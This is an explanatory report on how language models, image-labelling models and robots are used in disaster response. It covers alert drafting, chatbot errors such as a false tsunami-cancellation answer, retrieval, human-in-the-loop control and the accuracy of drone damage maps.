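# Generative AI and Robots in Disaster Response: Limits of Reliability and Human Oversight

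## Disaster response, generative models and field robots: the basics

Disaster response is the work of saving lives and limiting damage during and just after an earthquake, flood, wildfire or industrial accident. Fire services, police, medical teams, civil protection agencies and volunteers still do most of this work by hand and by radio. Many now fly drones, drive robots into places too dangerous for people, and try out software that sorts images or writes text. In *Harnessing AI and robotics in humanitarian assistance and disaster response*, Manzini, Murphy and colleagues count 387 natural hazards and disasters worldwide in 2022 and report that AI researchers have struggled to make their computer vision tools work in real disasters.

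Crews used robots at Chernobyl in 1986 to measure radiation and clean up, the first documented use of robots in disaster response according to *Athena* (2026), a paper on a new rescue robot. Responders also used robots at the World Trade Center in 2001 and at Fukushima in 2011. Interest in generative models, which produce new text, images or plans, is much more recent. *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios* (Domfeh and Dancy, 2025) reviews systems including DisasterResponseGPT, a language model that takes in disaster response guidelines and drafts plans within seconds for a person to check.

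### Who decides, and how fast

One person, the incident commander, is in charge at the scene. A US training manual, the Emergency Management Institute's *Emergency Operations Center/Incident Command System Interface* (2025), describes the usual division of labour. The commander directs the crews and chooses the tactics. The emergency operations centre, which may be an office or an online meeting, gathers information, finds personnel and equipment, and helps inform the public. Its staff do not normally give orders to crews. Senior officials set policy and give the commander authority, but they do not choose the tactics.

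In the manual's example, a parent reports at 4:30 on a chilly autumn afternoon that a seven-year-old may have wandered into a large wood beside the coast. The commander has a search group and an investigation group, each under a supervisor who reports to the commander, while the operations centre adds staff to find whatever else the search needs. A drone pilot would fit into the search group, and software that summarises incoming calls would more likely run in the operations centre. According to the manual, emergency plans usually fail where command and coordination overlap. A live damage map falls within that overlap because the commander and the operations centre can both see it, so someone has to decide beforehand who acts on it.

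A country's authorities remain in charge when foreign help arrives. Guidelines from INSARAG (2021), the United Nations network for urban search and rescue, support sending international teams only when a disaster has overwhelmed the country's own capacity and its authorities agree to accept help. According to *Urban Search and Rescue* (2021), a team that has arrived keeps searching until it is told to stop.

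After a big earthquake there are far more collapsed buildings than rescue teams. *Placing engineering in the earthquake response and the survival chain* describes how rescuers choose among them. They first work with local agencies to search whole neighbourhoods for buildings that may hold survivors, looking above all for voids, the spaces that stay open inside a collapsed structure. Before entering a building, they weigh how likely a victim is to survive against how long the rescue would take. Choosing the wrong building takes time away from the others, and the main hope for drones and image models is that they will improve this choice.

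Hours matter because trapped people's chances of survival fall quickly. *Major Earthquakes of the Past Decade (2000-2010)*, a review, cites a comparison of earthquakes in China (1976), Italy (1980) and Armenia (1988). Of the people who got out of the rubble and survived, 85–95% were out within 24 hours. That figure partly reflects the easy rescues happening first, so it is not a survival rate. But the same comparison found that only half of the people trapped for two to six days in Turkey and China survived.

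Professionals do little of the early rescue work. *Investigating Lushan Earthquake Victims' Individual Behavior Response and Rescue Organization* found that 94% of the victims it studied from the earthquake in Lushan, China, were free in less than two hours. About 82% got out by themselves, and 1% had help from a professional rescue team. *Rehabilitation Approach After Earthquake Disaster* reports that after the 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye, members of the public did most of the digging for the first 72 hours, and trained teams took over later. Some victims were under the debris for four hours, others for ten days. A robot that travels with a professional team will therefore miss most of the easy rescues and be left with the deep or dangerous ones.

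Recovery takes place over a longer period than the immediate response. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) has one framework for the immediate work of saving lives and stabilising the situation and another for long-term rebuilding, according to Tulane University's *The FEMA National Disaster Recovery Framework*. Response, recovery and rebuilding often happen at the same time, as FEMA's *National Disaster Recovery Framework* page notes, but the distinction is still useful for judging a machine because it affects how much time people have to check its output. An official who doubts a damage label during recovery can send an inspector the following week, while a commander on the first night has to act on the label or ignore it.

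### Text, labels and moving machines

People use the term "AI in disasters" for several technologies that fail in different ways: software that writes, software that labels data, and robots.

A generative model creates new content. The best-known type is the language model, which learns from huge amounts of text and then produces its own, such as a flood warning, a summary of field reports or a draft evacuation plan. Some language models also take images as input. Their typical failure is the hallucination. SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), an evidence review by European science academies, describes hallucinations as output that sounds plausible but is wrong and misleading.

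An image-labelling model takes a photograph from a drone or satellite and returns only a category or a score, such as "destroyed" for a roof or 0.83 for the chance that a shape in the water is a person. It cannot invent a street name or a shelter, but it can mislabel a thousand houses in a few minutes.

A robot is a machine that moves through the world, and it does not need to contain any AI. Drones are robots, as are the tracked vehicles that climb stairs in burned-out factories. At disaster sites, people still steer most of these machines and usually interpret the data they send back. According to SAPEA, civil protection agencies mostly work from raw drone photographs and video. *Optimizing Start Locations in Ergodic Search for Disaster Response* (2025) describes human operators as crucial, from choosing where a robot starts to guiding it over difficult terrain. Direct remote control of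 this kind is called teleoperation, and engineers are still working to make it easier. In *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems* (2026), operators jointly controlled a ground robot and a drone in a simulated nuclear accident. Their tasks were to find a radiation source, close it off with a valve and bring back a dummy victim.

The preference for steering robots comes partly from the users themselves. In the study *Situational Graphs for Robotic First Responders* (2024), first responders tried a robot that could explore and map by itself. They liked being able to adjust its autonomy and take over, but were more comfortable with "teleoperation first, autonomy second" than with the designers' reverse order. This may be changing for drones. By February 2026, more than 1,000 US public safety agencies, including police forces, had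 the federal waivers they need to automate drone flights, according to Techdirt's *drone as first responder* coverage, though some may not have started a programme.

Of these systems, only robots can hurt someone directly. Hossain reports in *Drones Are Already on the Front Lines of Wildfire Response* (2026) that US agencies already use drones to ignite controlled burns as well as to map wildfires. Lichtenfeld, Bark and colleagues describe in *Lessons from the Field* (2026) how operators at a German chemical plant had a robot open a valve beside a reactor full of explosive gas, knowing that the movement might set off a detonation. A machine that carries fire or opens valves can do damage even under perfect human control, however capable its software is.

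Text and labels do harm only when somebody acts on them, such as when a crew skips a street because a map wrongly shows it as undamaged, or a family drives towards a closed bridge that a chatbot listed as open. The person's decision to act is a real safeguard when a trained commander can compare other sources, but a weak one when a frightened resident is relying on a phone. There is no such decision when the model's output controls a motor directly, as in a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements.

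### In, on or out of the loop

Engineers use "the loop" to refer to how much a person decides, and when. For example, a drone that finds a possible survivor while searching a flooded river could just report the position, offer to drop a flotation device and wait for approval, or drop it on its own.

The example closely resembles DroneResponse, an existing system that Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer (2020) describe in *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions*. Their group was developing it with emergency responders, including firefighters in South Bend, Indiana. Each drone runs an image model on board. When the model's confidence in a sighting passes a preset threshold, the drone raises an alert and starts to follow the person. It then compares the rescue boat's estimated arrival with the time a second drone would need to deliver a flotation device, and decides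 whether to request the delivery. People can correct the drone's reasoning with information it lacks. For example, the boat may be closer than estimated, or the victim may be unconscious, hidden under branches, or sitting safely on a rock.

With a **human in the loop**, the system acts only after a person approves the action. This includes a drone that only reports and one that hovers until someone presses "drop". With a **human on the loop**, the drone makes the drop by itself within set limits while a person watches and can cancel it. Those limits are the operational design domain, the stated conditions under which a system is meant to work, such as daylight and wind below a certain speed. With a **human out of the loop**, the drone makes the drop without routine supervision, though someone may still be able to switch it off.

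*Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) explains that a system with people in the loop stops for human decisions at key points, while one with people on the loop gains speed by using the machine's full autonomy. Human approval is useful only if the operator can understand and question the recommendation, SAPEA notes, and supervision from on the loop requires the operator to notice when something is going wrong. SAPEA found no evidence yet on which level of control suits which task in a crisis.

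These terms describe single actions rather than a whole aircraft. The same drone may hold its altitude on its own, follow a swimmer under supervision, and need a person's approval before it releases anything. In the scheme of Agrawal and colleagues, operators grant these permissions one by one and can withdraw them in flight, for example when the weather changes to conditions that the image model's training did not cover. If the radio link breaks while a drone is acting under supervision, the supervisor can no longer cancel anything, and the human is out of the loop until the link returns, whether or not anyone chose that.

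Supply drops by drone are no longer unusual either. DroneXL's *Nepal Asks Abroad For Cargo Drones As China Flies 47 Next Door* (2026) reports that Nepal's authorities first tested a 220-pound cargo drone within four days of the 2026 flood. They also asked other countries for more heavy-lift aircraft, while neighboring China was flying 47 cargo drones. Drops at this scale can injure the people they are meant to help.

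### Degraded conditions and the errors they cause

Disasters take away much of what software and robots rely on. Power fails, and telephones stop working with it. *Major Earthquakes of the Past Decade (2000-2010)* reports that survivors of the earthquake in Bam, Iran, could not call for help for hours, and that Pakistan had no communication or rescue service for three days. Smoke and dust block cameras, water gets into electronics, and steel in walls weakens radio signals. Maps show streets and staircases that no longer exist.

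Disaster conditions also impair people's performance. Crews work long shifts among the dead and injured, and *A Qualitative Preliminary Study on the Secondary Trauma Experiences*, a study of searchers after the 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye, concludes that all search and rescue teams need psychological support. According to SAPEA, time pressure and uncertainty also change how people take in information and bias their decisions. The person responsible for catching a machine's mistakes may therefore be least able to do so when those mistakes become more frequent.

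A false positive is a false alarm, such as a floating log that the drone reports as a swimmer. A false negative is a missed detection, such as a swimmer the drone fails to detect. Lowering the confidence threshold reduces the number of missed people but increases the number of false alarms. A human in the loop helps mainly with false positives, because the operator receives an alert to check only when the drone reports something.

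Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it processes in use. A model trained on photographs of intact objects may do badly on burned and bent ones, and Lichtenfeld and colleagues observe that training datasets rarely include these. Disasters make such gaps likely because they are rare and the next one may involve a hazard with no past examples.

Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a drone's detection model is well calibrated and gives a hundred sightings a confidence of 80%, about eighty of them are people. SAPEA warns that current models can be overconfident, especially under distribution shift. A threshold that an operator chose on clear-weather footage may therefore let through many more false alarms in smoke, because the model still gives them high confidence.

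## Language models for warnings, plans and emergency calls

Many US emergency managers already use language models, some without their employer's approval. *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (Greenberg and Anderson, 2026) reports on workshops and interviews that Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute, held with 49 people from 37 organisations. Language models were the kind of AI that participants most often mentioned using. They used them for research, note-taking, summaries, translation, exercise scenarios and incident action plans. Some had a model that their organisation had approved. Others used personal accounts and entered only public information because they did not fully understand where their data went. People who join workshops about AI are probably keener on it than most, so the study is better evidence of what the uses are than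 of how common they are.

According to *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026), most agencies do not permit staff to use generative AI, but experts think the practice is already widespread in state and local departments. One of these experts, Laura Myers of the University of Alabama, described a case from October 2026. After Hurricane Isaias came ashore, a county emergency manager asked a chatbot for a graphic of where a "sting jet" of high winds might threaten the Alabama coast, and published the result. The graphic was meteorologically wrong, but a meteorologist noticed only after publication. It did serve the manager's aim of getting residents to take the county's risk seriously, which may be why nobody stopped it.

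### Drafting and translating alerts

An official drafting an alert gives a language model the facts of the event, the affected area and any standing guidance, then corrects and sends the short message it returns. Many human-written alerts could be improved. *Alert! Crafting evidence-based warning messages with Generative AI*, by Snair, Miller and Erwin, includes a simulated alert about an ammonia leak that orders everyone in the "ERZ" to "initiate SIP protocols", meaning shelter in place. A language model can put this into plain English in seconds. But the alert also forbids people to evacuate, and if the model dropped that instruction, people might go outdoors into the gas.

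Researchers have also trained models specifically to write warnings. *CrisiText* (2025) is a collection of more than 100,000 crisis events, each paired with a warning in English. A language model generated the warnings from official safety guidance and expert advice on tone. To check the quality, annotators read the events so far and chose between two candidate warnings, one good and one from a set of bad ones.

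In *CrisiLangs*, Gonella, Menini and Guerini (2026) extended the collection by having native speakers translate 1,000 of the warnings into Italian, Bulgarian, German and Greek. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, on all five languages together and had it write warnings for 100 new events. They compared its output with the reference warnings using ROUGE-L, which measures shared wording on a scale from 0 to 1. At the least random setting, the extra training raised the score from 0.211 to 0.331. Before the extra training, the model's warnings were far too short, using little more than half of the 300 characters allowed. One native speaker per language also compared versions of 50 warnings, and each chose the less random versions most often.

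A warning with the wrong street name would score almost as well on ROUGE-L as a correct one, because nearly all of its words would match. The speakers judged grammar and compliance with the task. The results are good evidence that even a small model can learn the form of a warning in five languages, but they provide little evidence about whether an official could send one unedited.

The alternative is to write the alert in English and translate it. Gonella and colleagues cite an evaluation of translation systems on crisis texts in 30 languages, which found substantially worse quality for languages with little training data and for translation out of English, the direction a US county needs. Translations out of English are also the hardest to check, because the official who approves the English alert may not be able to read the Haitian Creole version.

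Language models are in everyday, often informal use for drafting, while more automated tools are still in development. Texas Connect's *AI to the rescue?* describes a multilingual chatbot for emergency guidance that University of Texas researchers are building with money from the city of Austin. One official told Greenberg and Anderson that her city was building dispatch software that would send notifications automatically once a person approved them.

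### Summaries for the operations centre

Participants in the Aspen Digital study most often said their hardest task was turning field reports, weather data, news and social media posts into information a commander can use. One rural manager described filtering "a lot of white noise" for the few items that partner agencies needed.

In *Emergency Management of Tomorrow Research*, Barr, Lesperance and colleagues (2025) at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory drew on three exercises with practitioners in 2025, working for the US Department of Homeland Security. Practitioners here also said that separate computer systems left gaps in what each agency knew, and they wanted one shared picture built from live feeds, maps and AI. Most of the remedies the team profiles are common data standards, records of where each item came from, and procedures for missing or degraded data. Without these, a language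 model would summarise whichever fragments reached it.

Some staff already paste reports into a model and ask for a summary, which they then check themselves. Purpose-built systems are at an earlier stage. Texas A&M Stories' *Researchers develop AI tool to improve crisis communication* (2026) describes a language model that sorts social media posts by type of event, whether they are informative, and the kind of humanitarian information they contain, such as a request for rescue. The researchers used posts from past disasters that people had already labelled, and nobody has yet deployed the system during a live disaster. Like any labelling model, it can make mistakes, such as labelling a trapped family's plea "not informative".

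A written summary can also contain invented details, but a duty officer who doubts a sentence can look up its source. Omissions are harder to catch. If the summary left out a report of a cracked dam, the officer would have to read all the original reports to notice.

### Plans and paperwork

Planners usually give a language model an existing plan, the latest situation report and a few questions. The model returns a list of tasks for the next shift or a draft of a new plan, as with DisasterResponseGPT. Emergency plans are long, and one participant in the study by Greenberg and Anderson complained of having to flip through 120 pages during an incident. Another participant, the only emergency manager in his jurisdiction, has a language model do research overnight for the plans he works on during the day.

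The biggest reported savings are in paperwork. A state official said that an internal language model had cut the time to prepare a request for a federal disaster declaration from several days to hours. Another jurisdiction reported spending over 90% less on contractors for one document-heavy process. These are the users' own figures, and nobody seems to have measured whether the documents got better or worse. Laboratory staff also wrote parts of the PNNL report with their own generative AI platform, then reviewed and edited the text.

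Who checks a draft plan depends on staffing. In one jurisdiction, a language model assesses plans against set criteria, and an experienced planner then validates the result. Many others could not do this, because more than half of local US emergency agencies have at most one full-time employee. In those agencies, the person who writes the prompt also reviews the output. Managers in the study worried most about less experienced staff, who might miss an error and base a recommendation on it.

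### Emergency calls

Once software has transcribed an emergency call, a language model could translate it, pick out the address and injuries, or suggest how urgent it is. The call-taker can read the address back to the caller, a quick check that most other uses lack. Ranking calls by urgency is riskier than transcribing them, because a caller wrongly ranked low waits longer for help. The European Union's AI Act lists such ranking as high-risk.

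Most of this work is still research or proposals. Gonella and colleagues mention a 2024 research system that extracts the relevant facts from a call and shows them to the call-taker. In the Aspen Digital study, officials from every sector saw potential for AI in call centres that serve survivors or clients, including lines for aid and information as well as rescue.

Private companies have moved faster, using the radio traffic that follows a call. CrimeRadar, a US app, uses AI to summarise public dispatch audio and sends the summaries to residents' phones. Fire & Safety Journal Americas' *AI-generated alerts in Colorado apps reported inaccurate fire and shooting incidents* (2026) describes several of its errors. On 30 January 2026, the app alerted some residents around Frederick to a commercial fire downtown, but the radio traffic was from a training exercise. In Boulder, it reported that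 a firefighter had gone to hospital after a medical emergency. No Boulder firefighter was hurt that day, and a fire department spokesperson said the system had misheard the audio, summarised it wrongly and then added an assumption.

Nextdoor, a neighbourhood social network that gets its alerts from an AI company, mistakenly reported an active shooter at a federal building in Boulder, and worried residents called the dispatch centre. Police said the system had picked up an old online post.

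CrimeRadar tells users to verify alerts with official sources, but they see this disclaimer above the summary, after opening the alert. Both companies delete alerts they know to be wrong, but a police spokesperson pointed out that residents cannot tell from a deletion whether the event happened. Because of the app, the Frederick fire district now plans to hold its exercises on a radio channel that the public cannot hear.

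### Answering the public

When residents ask a chatbot directly, no official sees the answer before they do. The best-known failure followed the magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula on 29 July 2025. According to Businger (2025), an atmospheric scientist at the University of Hawaiʻi, the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center had issued a warning for all of Hawaii by 2:43 p.m. local time. That evening Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, answered that the center had cancelled the warning at 3:23 p.m. and that Hawaii was safe. The warning stayed in force until after 10:30 p.m., as The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information* (2025) reports. Beaty's *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that* (2025) also describes the false cancellation.

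Grok repeated the claim to several users and incorrectly cited sources for it. Four minutes after one of the false answers, it correctly told another user that evacuations were under way. Someone who asked only once could not have known whether the answer was correct. The tsunami did no major damage, so the mistake probably caused little harm that night.

The evidence against Google is weaker. Social media users complained that the AI overviews above its search results also gave false information about the warnings. One critic called an overview "dangerously wrong", but had made it appear by adding "+ai" to the search. Google replied that its search updates quickly as new information appears, and that it now showed a dedicated alert for the topic.

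Official chatbots can fail in ways that are harder to notice. The California Department of Forestry and Fire Protection (Cal Fire) offers the public a chatbot that draws its answers from two of the agency's websites. Reporters tested it for The Markup's *California's fire protection agency made an AI chatbot* (2025). It correctly listed the active fires but could not provide information about evacuation orders. When asked whether the Ranch Fire was contained, it gave a figure of 50% from a six-day-old update, when the true figure was 85%. A question about an "evacuation kit" produced a packing list, but the same question about a "go bag" produced only a link or a reply saying it was not sure.

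Sanchez, a Cal Fire spokesperson, said that about five people had tested the chatbot before launch by submitting questions they expected from the public. The agency was improving it by reading the questions people asked. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, said that an agency should set its performance criteria before choosing a vendor.

### Retrieval, step by step

Cal Fire's chatbot illustrates both the appeal and the limits of retrieval, the most common remedy for hallucination. A language model on its own answers from patterns that it learned in training, which ended months or years ago. Retrieval gives it documents to work from at the moment of the question:

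1. Staff choose the approved documents, and software cuts them into short passages. It usually turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. When a question arrives, the software converts it in the same way and finds the closest passages. For fast-changing facts, it can instead query a live service, such as the weather service's list of active alerts.
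3. The software puts these passages into the prompt, with an instruction to answer from them and to admit when they do not contain the answer.
4. The model writes the answer and cites the passages, so that a reader can check it.

In an invented example, the sheriff of Alder County warns residents of Zone 6 at 3:10 p.m. that a wildfire is approaching and that they should prepare to leave. At 4:40 p.m. the sheriff orders them to leave and to drive north on County Road 12, because the fire has reached Mill Road. There is a shelter at the fairground. The county's information officer asks a language model to write an alert of at most 300 characters.

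Without retrieval, the model knows how evacuation alerts sound but nothing about this fire. It may leave blanks for the road and shelter, or it may make them up. With retrieval, the search finds the sheriff's order, and the model can produce this:

> Alder County Sheriff, 4:45 PM: Wildfire is moving into Zone 6, east of Alder Creek. Homes and lives are at risk. Leave now. Drive north on County Road 12. Do NOT use Mill Road; fire has reached it. Shelter is at the county fairground.

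Creative Good's *Disaster alerts reveal a better way to design tech* quotes warning researcher Jeannette Sutton's list of what an alert needs: its source, the hazard, the location, the consequences, the protective action and the time. This alert includes all six, and the officer can check each against the order in under a minute.

Suppose the software refreshes its documents only once an hour. The search finds the 3:10 warning but not the 4:40 order, and the model drafts an alert telling Zone 6 to get ready to leave. The draft matches its source and cites it correctly, but it is an hour and a half out of date. Or suppose the neighbouring county also has a Zone 6, and the search returns that county's order. The citation would again be genuine, but the alert would send people to a shelter on the wrong side of the fire.

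An omission is even harder to notice. If the officer asks for a shorter version, the model might cut the sentence about Mill Road. The remaining statements would all be true, and the alert would still pass Sutton's list because it includes a protective action. But if the county's published evacuation plan names Mill Road as the main way out of Zone 6, residents who know the plan are the most likely to drive into the fire. To catch the omission, the officer would have to check that each instruction in the sheriff's order appears in the draft, because the draft's citations only support what it still includes.

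Retrieval thus protects mainly against facts the model makes up. The stale figure for the Ranch Fire was a retrieval error of the first kind, and the "go bag" answers show that the search can also miss an existing page. For some facts, it may be better not to generate text. R Street Institute's *Cal Fire’s ‘innovation theater’ creates a chatbot safety risk* argues that Cal Fire should have connected its website directly to field reports and county evacuation data. A percentage or a list of evacuation zones does not need rewording, and the dedicated tsunami alert that Google described follows the same logic.

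### A test with real weather alerts

*False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (Fadurudeen, 2026) measured how much live data helps language models. The idea came from a flash flood warning in Tucson, Arizona, during which a chatbot without access to alerts answered that there were none, although the US National Weather Service had issued two.

The study recorded real alerts from 19 to 23 October 2026 and turned them into 117 cases: 69 with an active alert, 32 from US places with no alert and 16 from outside the United States. Claude Sonnet 4.6, by then no longer one of Anthropic's strongest models, answered each case under several set-ups. An answer counted as "false reassurance" if it denied an alert or a hazard while an official alert was active. The table gives Fadurudeen's results for four of the set-ups.

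| Set-up | False reassurance during an alert | Any alarm when there was no alert | Moderate or stronger alarm when there was no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system: live alerts and detailed instructions | 0 of 66 | 0 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| Live alerts, neutral instructions | 0 of 69 | 28 of 32 | 1 of 32 |
| No alerts, neutral instructions | 26 of 69 | 31 of 32 | 15 of 32 |
| No alerts, told to admit that it cannot see them | 31 of 69 | 32 of 32 | 15 of 32 |

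Live data eliminated false reassurance in this sample. Instructing the model to disclose that it lacked live data did not help, and the small rise from 26 falsely reassuring answers to 31 could easily be due to chance. With this instruction, 12 answers mentioned the missing data, but 31 others still described calm conditions or no immediate threat. In a fifth set-up, where the prompt contained only a question about how to prepare, every response was a question about what the user was preparing for, with no guidance.

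The model still raised false alarms when it had live data. With neutral instructions, it did so in 28 of the 32 cases without an alert, although almost all of these alarms were minor. Adding one sentence telling the model to say plainly when there are no alerts and not to invent urgency cut the number to 10. The full system's other instructions must also matter, because removing that sentence from the full system made almost no difference.

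This system had problems similar to the errors in the Alder County example. It looked up alerts for the centre of each city, although an alert's boundary may run between two streets. It gave the model only the headline and basic details of an alert, leaving out the official instructions on what to do. It also did not check whether an alert was real. In an early version of the dataset, all ten tsunami warnings were tests broadcast by the weather service. Fadurudeen discovered this by chance, because the model had identified one of them as a test. Three of the alert cases produced no answer, probably because the answers reached the system's length limit.

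The study was small, and its only judge, Fadurudeen, had also built the system. The full system's false reassurance rate was 9.1% under an initial, simpler scoring scheme and fell to zero when Fadurudeen wrote more detailed categories and applied them to every answer. The difference that live data made is large enough to remain credible despite these weaknesses. The zero rate is less certain, and the sample included no alerts with the most severe rating and essentially no tornadoes, hurricanes or wildfires.

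Agencies could learn as much from the study's method as from its results. An automatic search for reassuring phrases caught only 4 of the 57 false reassurances that Fadurudeen found by hand. Both this search and an earlier pilot with 16 cases wrongly suggested that the instruction to admit the blind spot had worked. The main test's 585 model calls cost $4.73, so the main expense is paying someone to read the answers. Even a small agency could afford a few days of this work before launching a chatbot.

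### What is on sale and what practitioners want

Buyers get little help with such judgements from the market. In *AI and the Future of Emergency Management*, Jensen, Riposo and colleagues (2026) surveyed it for RAND, a US research organisation, and found 1,179 relevant AI products from 717 companies. Of these, 53% serve disaster response, 36% recovery and 12% preparedness. The count covers all kinds of AI, including image analysis and forecasting, not just language models. Nearly half of the products are general-purpose tools not designed specifically for emergencies.

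The survey relied almost entirely on public information, much of it from the companies that sell the products. It did not test how well any product works and could not establish which ones agencies use successfully. It did show that buyers can find out little about the products. Most companies do not publish prices, and 68% do not advertise round-the-clock technical support, which is surprising for products meant for disasters. One in five products needs another product to work, and most need a continuous internet connection. Companies rarely provide verifiable assurance of AI governance, meaning evidence a buyer can check about how a company develops and controls its system.

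Jensen and colleagues also say more research is needed on the critical question of whether language models can effectively support emergency-management tasks. Many managers already use the models, but their evidence is mostly about time saved, and the formal tests cover narrow tasks. DisasterQA, a 2024 benchmark that Fadurudeen cites, scores models on disaster-response questions from online sources, so a model could do well on it and still leave Mill Road out of an alert.

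Participants in the Aspen Digital workshops identified 40 uses for AI. They gave most weight to making sense of incoming information, and about half as much to planning. Public warning ranked lower, even though they had named it most often as their most critical function, perhaps because they are reluctant to delegate the task where a mistake does the most harm. Aspen Digital's *AI for Disasters + Emergencies* (2026), which summarises both studies, concludes that AI may be most valuable where it helps staff draft, summarise, translate, search and check information faster.

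Thomas Manzini of Texas A&M University, who has deployed image models during hurricanes, thinks generative AI is most promising before and between disasters. In Data-Smart City Solutions' *How AI Helps Cities Manage Disaster Response Data*, he gives the examples of writing training materials and searching old documents for good practice. He hopes it will later combine many sources into a single dashboard for commanders, which is close to what the workshop participants want now.

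The evidence so far favours Manzini's order for text that a model writes. A planner who finds a wrong road in a draft in March can correct it before the fire season, and a mistake that a trainee spots in an exercise does no harm. On the first night of a fire there may be no time for such checks, as with damage labels. Preparedness also has the fewest products on the market. That may matter less than it seems, because two thirds of those products are general-purpose tools, and the lone official who does his research at night needed only a language model.

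## Automatic damage maps from drone images

Manzini's group at Texas A&M University built CLARKE, which uses non-generative image models to label the buildings and roads in a map stitched together from drone photographs by how badly damaged they look. Florida's response teams used it after Hurricane Debby in August 2024 and Hurricane Helene that September. *Challenges and Research Directions* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the first known operational use of such a system on drone imagery. By 2026 the group knew of one other system used this way, which had processed four maps after the flash floods in Valencia, Spain (Manzini, Johnson and colleagues, 2026, *Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment*).

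Retrieval would not help CLARKE, because its mistakes are wrong labels, not invented facts. Researchers can count wrong labels once they know the correct ones. But an official reading the map can find a wrong label harder to doubt than an odd sentence in generated text, because a house coloured green for "no damage" looks the same whether or not the model is right.

### From flight to damage list

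At the two hurricanes, the work went as follows:

1. A team flew a drone over the area and photographed it from above.
2. Mapping software stitched the photographs into an orthomosaic, a single image in which every pixel has a latitude and longitude.
3. The team sent the imagery to the Texas A&M researchers, who ran the model remotely.
4. Software laid existing building outlines over the image. CLARKE takes these from a public Microsoft dataset, so a house missing from the dataset gets no label at all.
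5. The model assigned a damage class to every pixel, and software added up the pixels inside each outline to give the building one label. The labels come from the Joint Damage Scale, which runs from no damage through minor and major damage to destroyed.
6. The researchers inspected the results and delivered them as maps, counts or lists.

The researchers had assumed that emergency managers would want the results as map files, but during Debby the operations centre had only one mapping specialist, who was soon overloaded. Between the storms, the researchers added spreadsheets and PDFs with street addresses, which anyone could open.

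The main reason to automate the labels is the volume of imagery. Manzini, Perali and Murphy (2025) report in *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* that drone teams at recent disasters delivered between 47 and 369 gigabytes a day, more than specialists could look through. Their model assessed 415 buildings, 222 after Hurricane Debby and 193 after Hurricane Helene, in about 18 minutes of computing time.

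### Blurred images and shifted outlines

Getting the imagery to the model took far longer. After hearing that a team had collected data, the researchers waited about a day before they could use it, mostly because of poor connections.

The connections also affected how much detail the model's input images contained. At Dekle Beach, on Florida's Gulf coast, the drone team shrank its map to 15 megabytes so that it would reach emergency managers sooner. Each pixel then covered 25.3 centimetres of ground. Another map from the same storm had pixels of 1.65 centimetres, fine enough to show individual roof tiles. The researchers judged the labels from the shrunken map invalid and did not pass them on. When they later ran the model on the full-resolution version, 82.6% of the labels changed.

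Misplaced building outlines caused a separate problem. Satellite positioning errors can put an outline partly on a lawn or a neighbour's roof, and the model then assesses whatever lies inside it. When the researchers corrected 46 outlines at Dekle Beach by hand and ran the model again, 39.1% of the labels changed.

Both percentages correspond to whole numbers of those 46 buildings, 38 and 18, so they were probably calculated from that sample. They show that the model is sensitive to blur and misalignment, but the rates could be quite different in another town.

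The comparisons also do not measure accuracy, because each set one run of the model against another and checked neither against the true damage. A changed label may have gone from right to wrong, from wrong to right, or from one wrong answer to another. *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments* restates the 39.1% as a loss of performance, but the comparison cannot support that claim.

The model processed 415 buildings, but that total appears to include Dekle Beach, whose labels the team withheld. The people in charge therefore probably received labels for fewer buildings.

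### How often the labels are right

The best measurement comes from a test on disasters that the models had not seen. Manzini and colleagues used a dataset of 21,716 labelled buildings from ten US disasters. They trained eight models on six of the disasters and tested them on the other four: two hurricanes, a tornado outbreak and a wildfire. They scored each damage class by F1, a number between 0 and 1. For the class "destroyed", F1 combines the share of the model's "destroyed" labels that are correct with the share of destroyed buildings that the model finds. Macro F1 averages the scores of all classes equally, so rare kinds of damage count as much as common ones.

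The model used in Florida scored 0.554 with corrected outlines and 0.524 with uncorrected ones, compared with 0.175 for random guessing. It had clearly learned something about damage, but it was wrong too often for anyone to rely on its label for a single house. Misalignment lowered the score by only 0.03 in this test, much less than one might expect from the 39.1% figure, although the outlines at Dekle Beach may have been worse.

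A newer version of the building model was used in a large exercise in May 2026, when drone teams in Florida and Missouri practised sending imagery to a central office. It labelled 320 buildings with a micro F1 of 0.834, which here is the share of correct labels. Only 31 of the buildings had any damage, so a program that labelled every building "no damage" would have scored about 0.90. Manzini and colleagues conclude that the model is mature, which seems too generous, though they note that the exercise was a better test of the workflow. The model could not classify a long factory building with no obvious damage, perhaps because its training data included few large buildings. It also had trouble with shadows in images from early morning and late afternoon, so the researchers advise pilots to fly near midday when they can.

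X's *Twenty Minutes to 96% Accuracy* reports a much higher figure from a pilot in Kansas City with Bellwether, a commercial platform. The fire department photographed 407 homes with one drone, and the software assessed them in 20 minutes with 96% accuracy. Sixty volunteers on foot took a full afternoon to reach similar accuracy. However, the neighbourhood was intact, and city staff had replaced some of the photographs with generated images of tornado damage, which may be easier to recognise than real damage. Government Technology reports that the city wanted to know whether such tools could speed up the preliminary damage assessment it files with FEMA, a task that leaves more time for checking than a rescue does.

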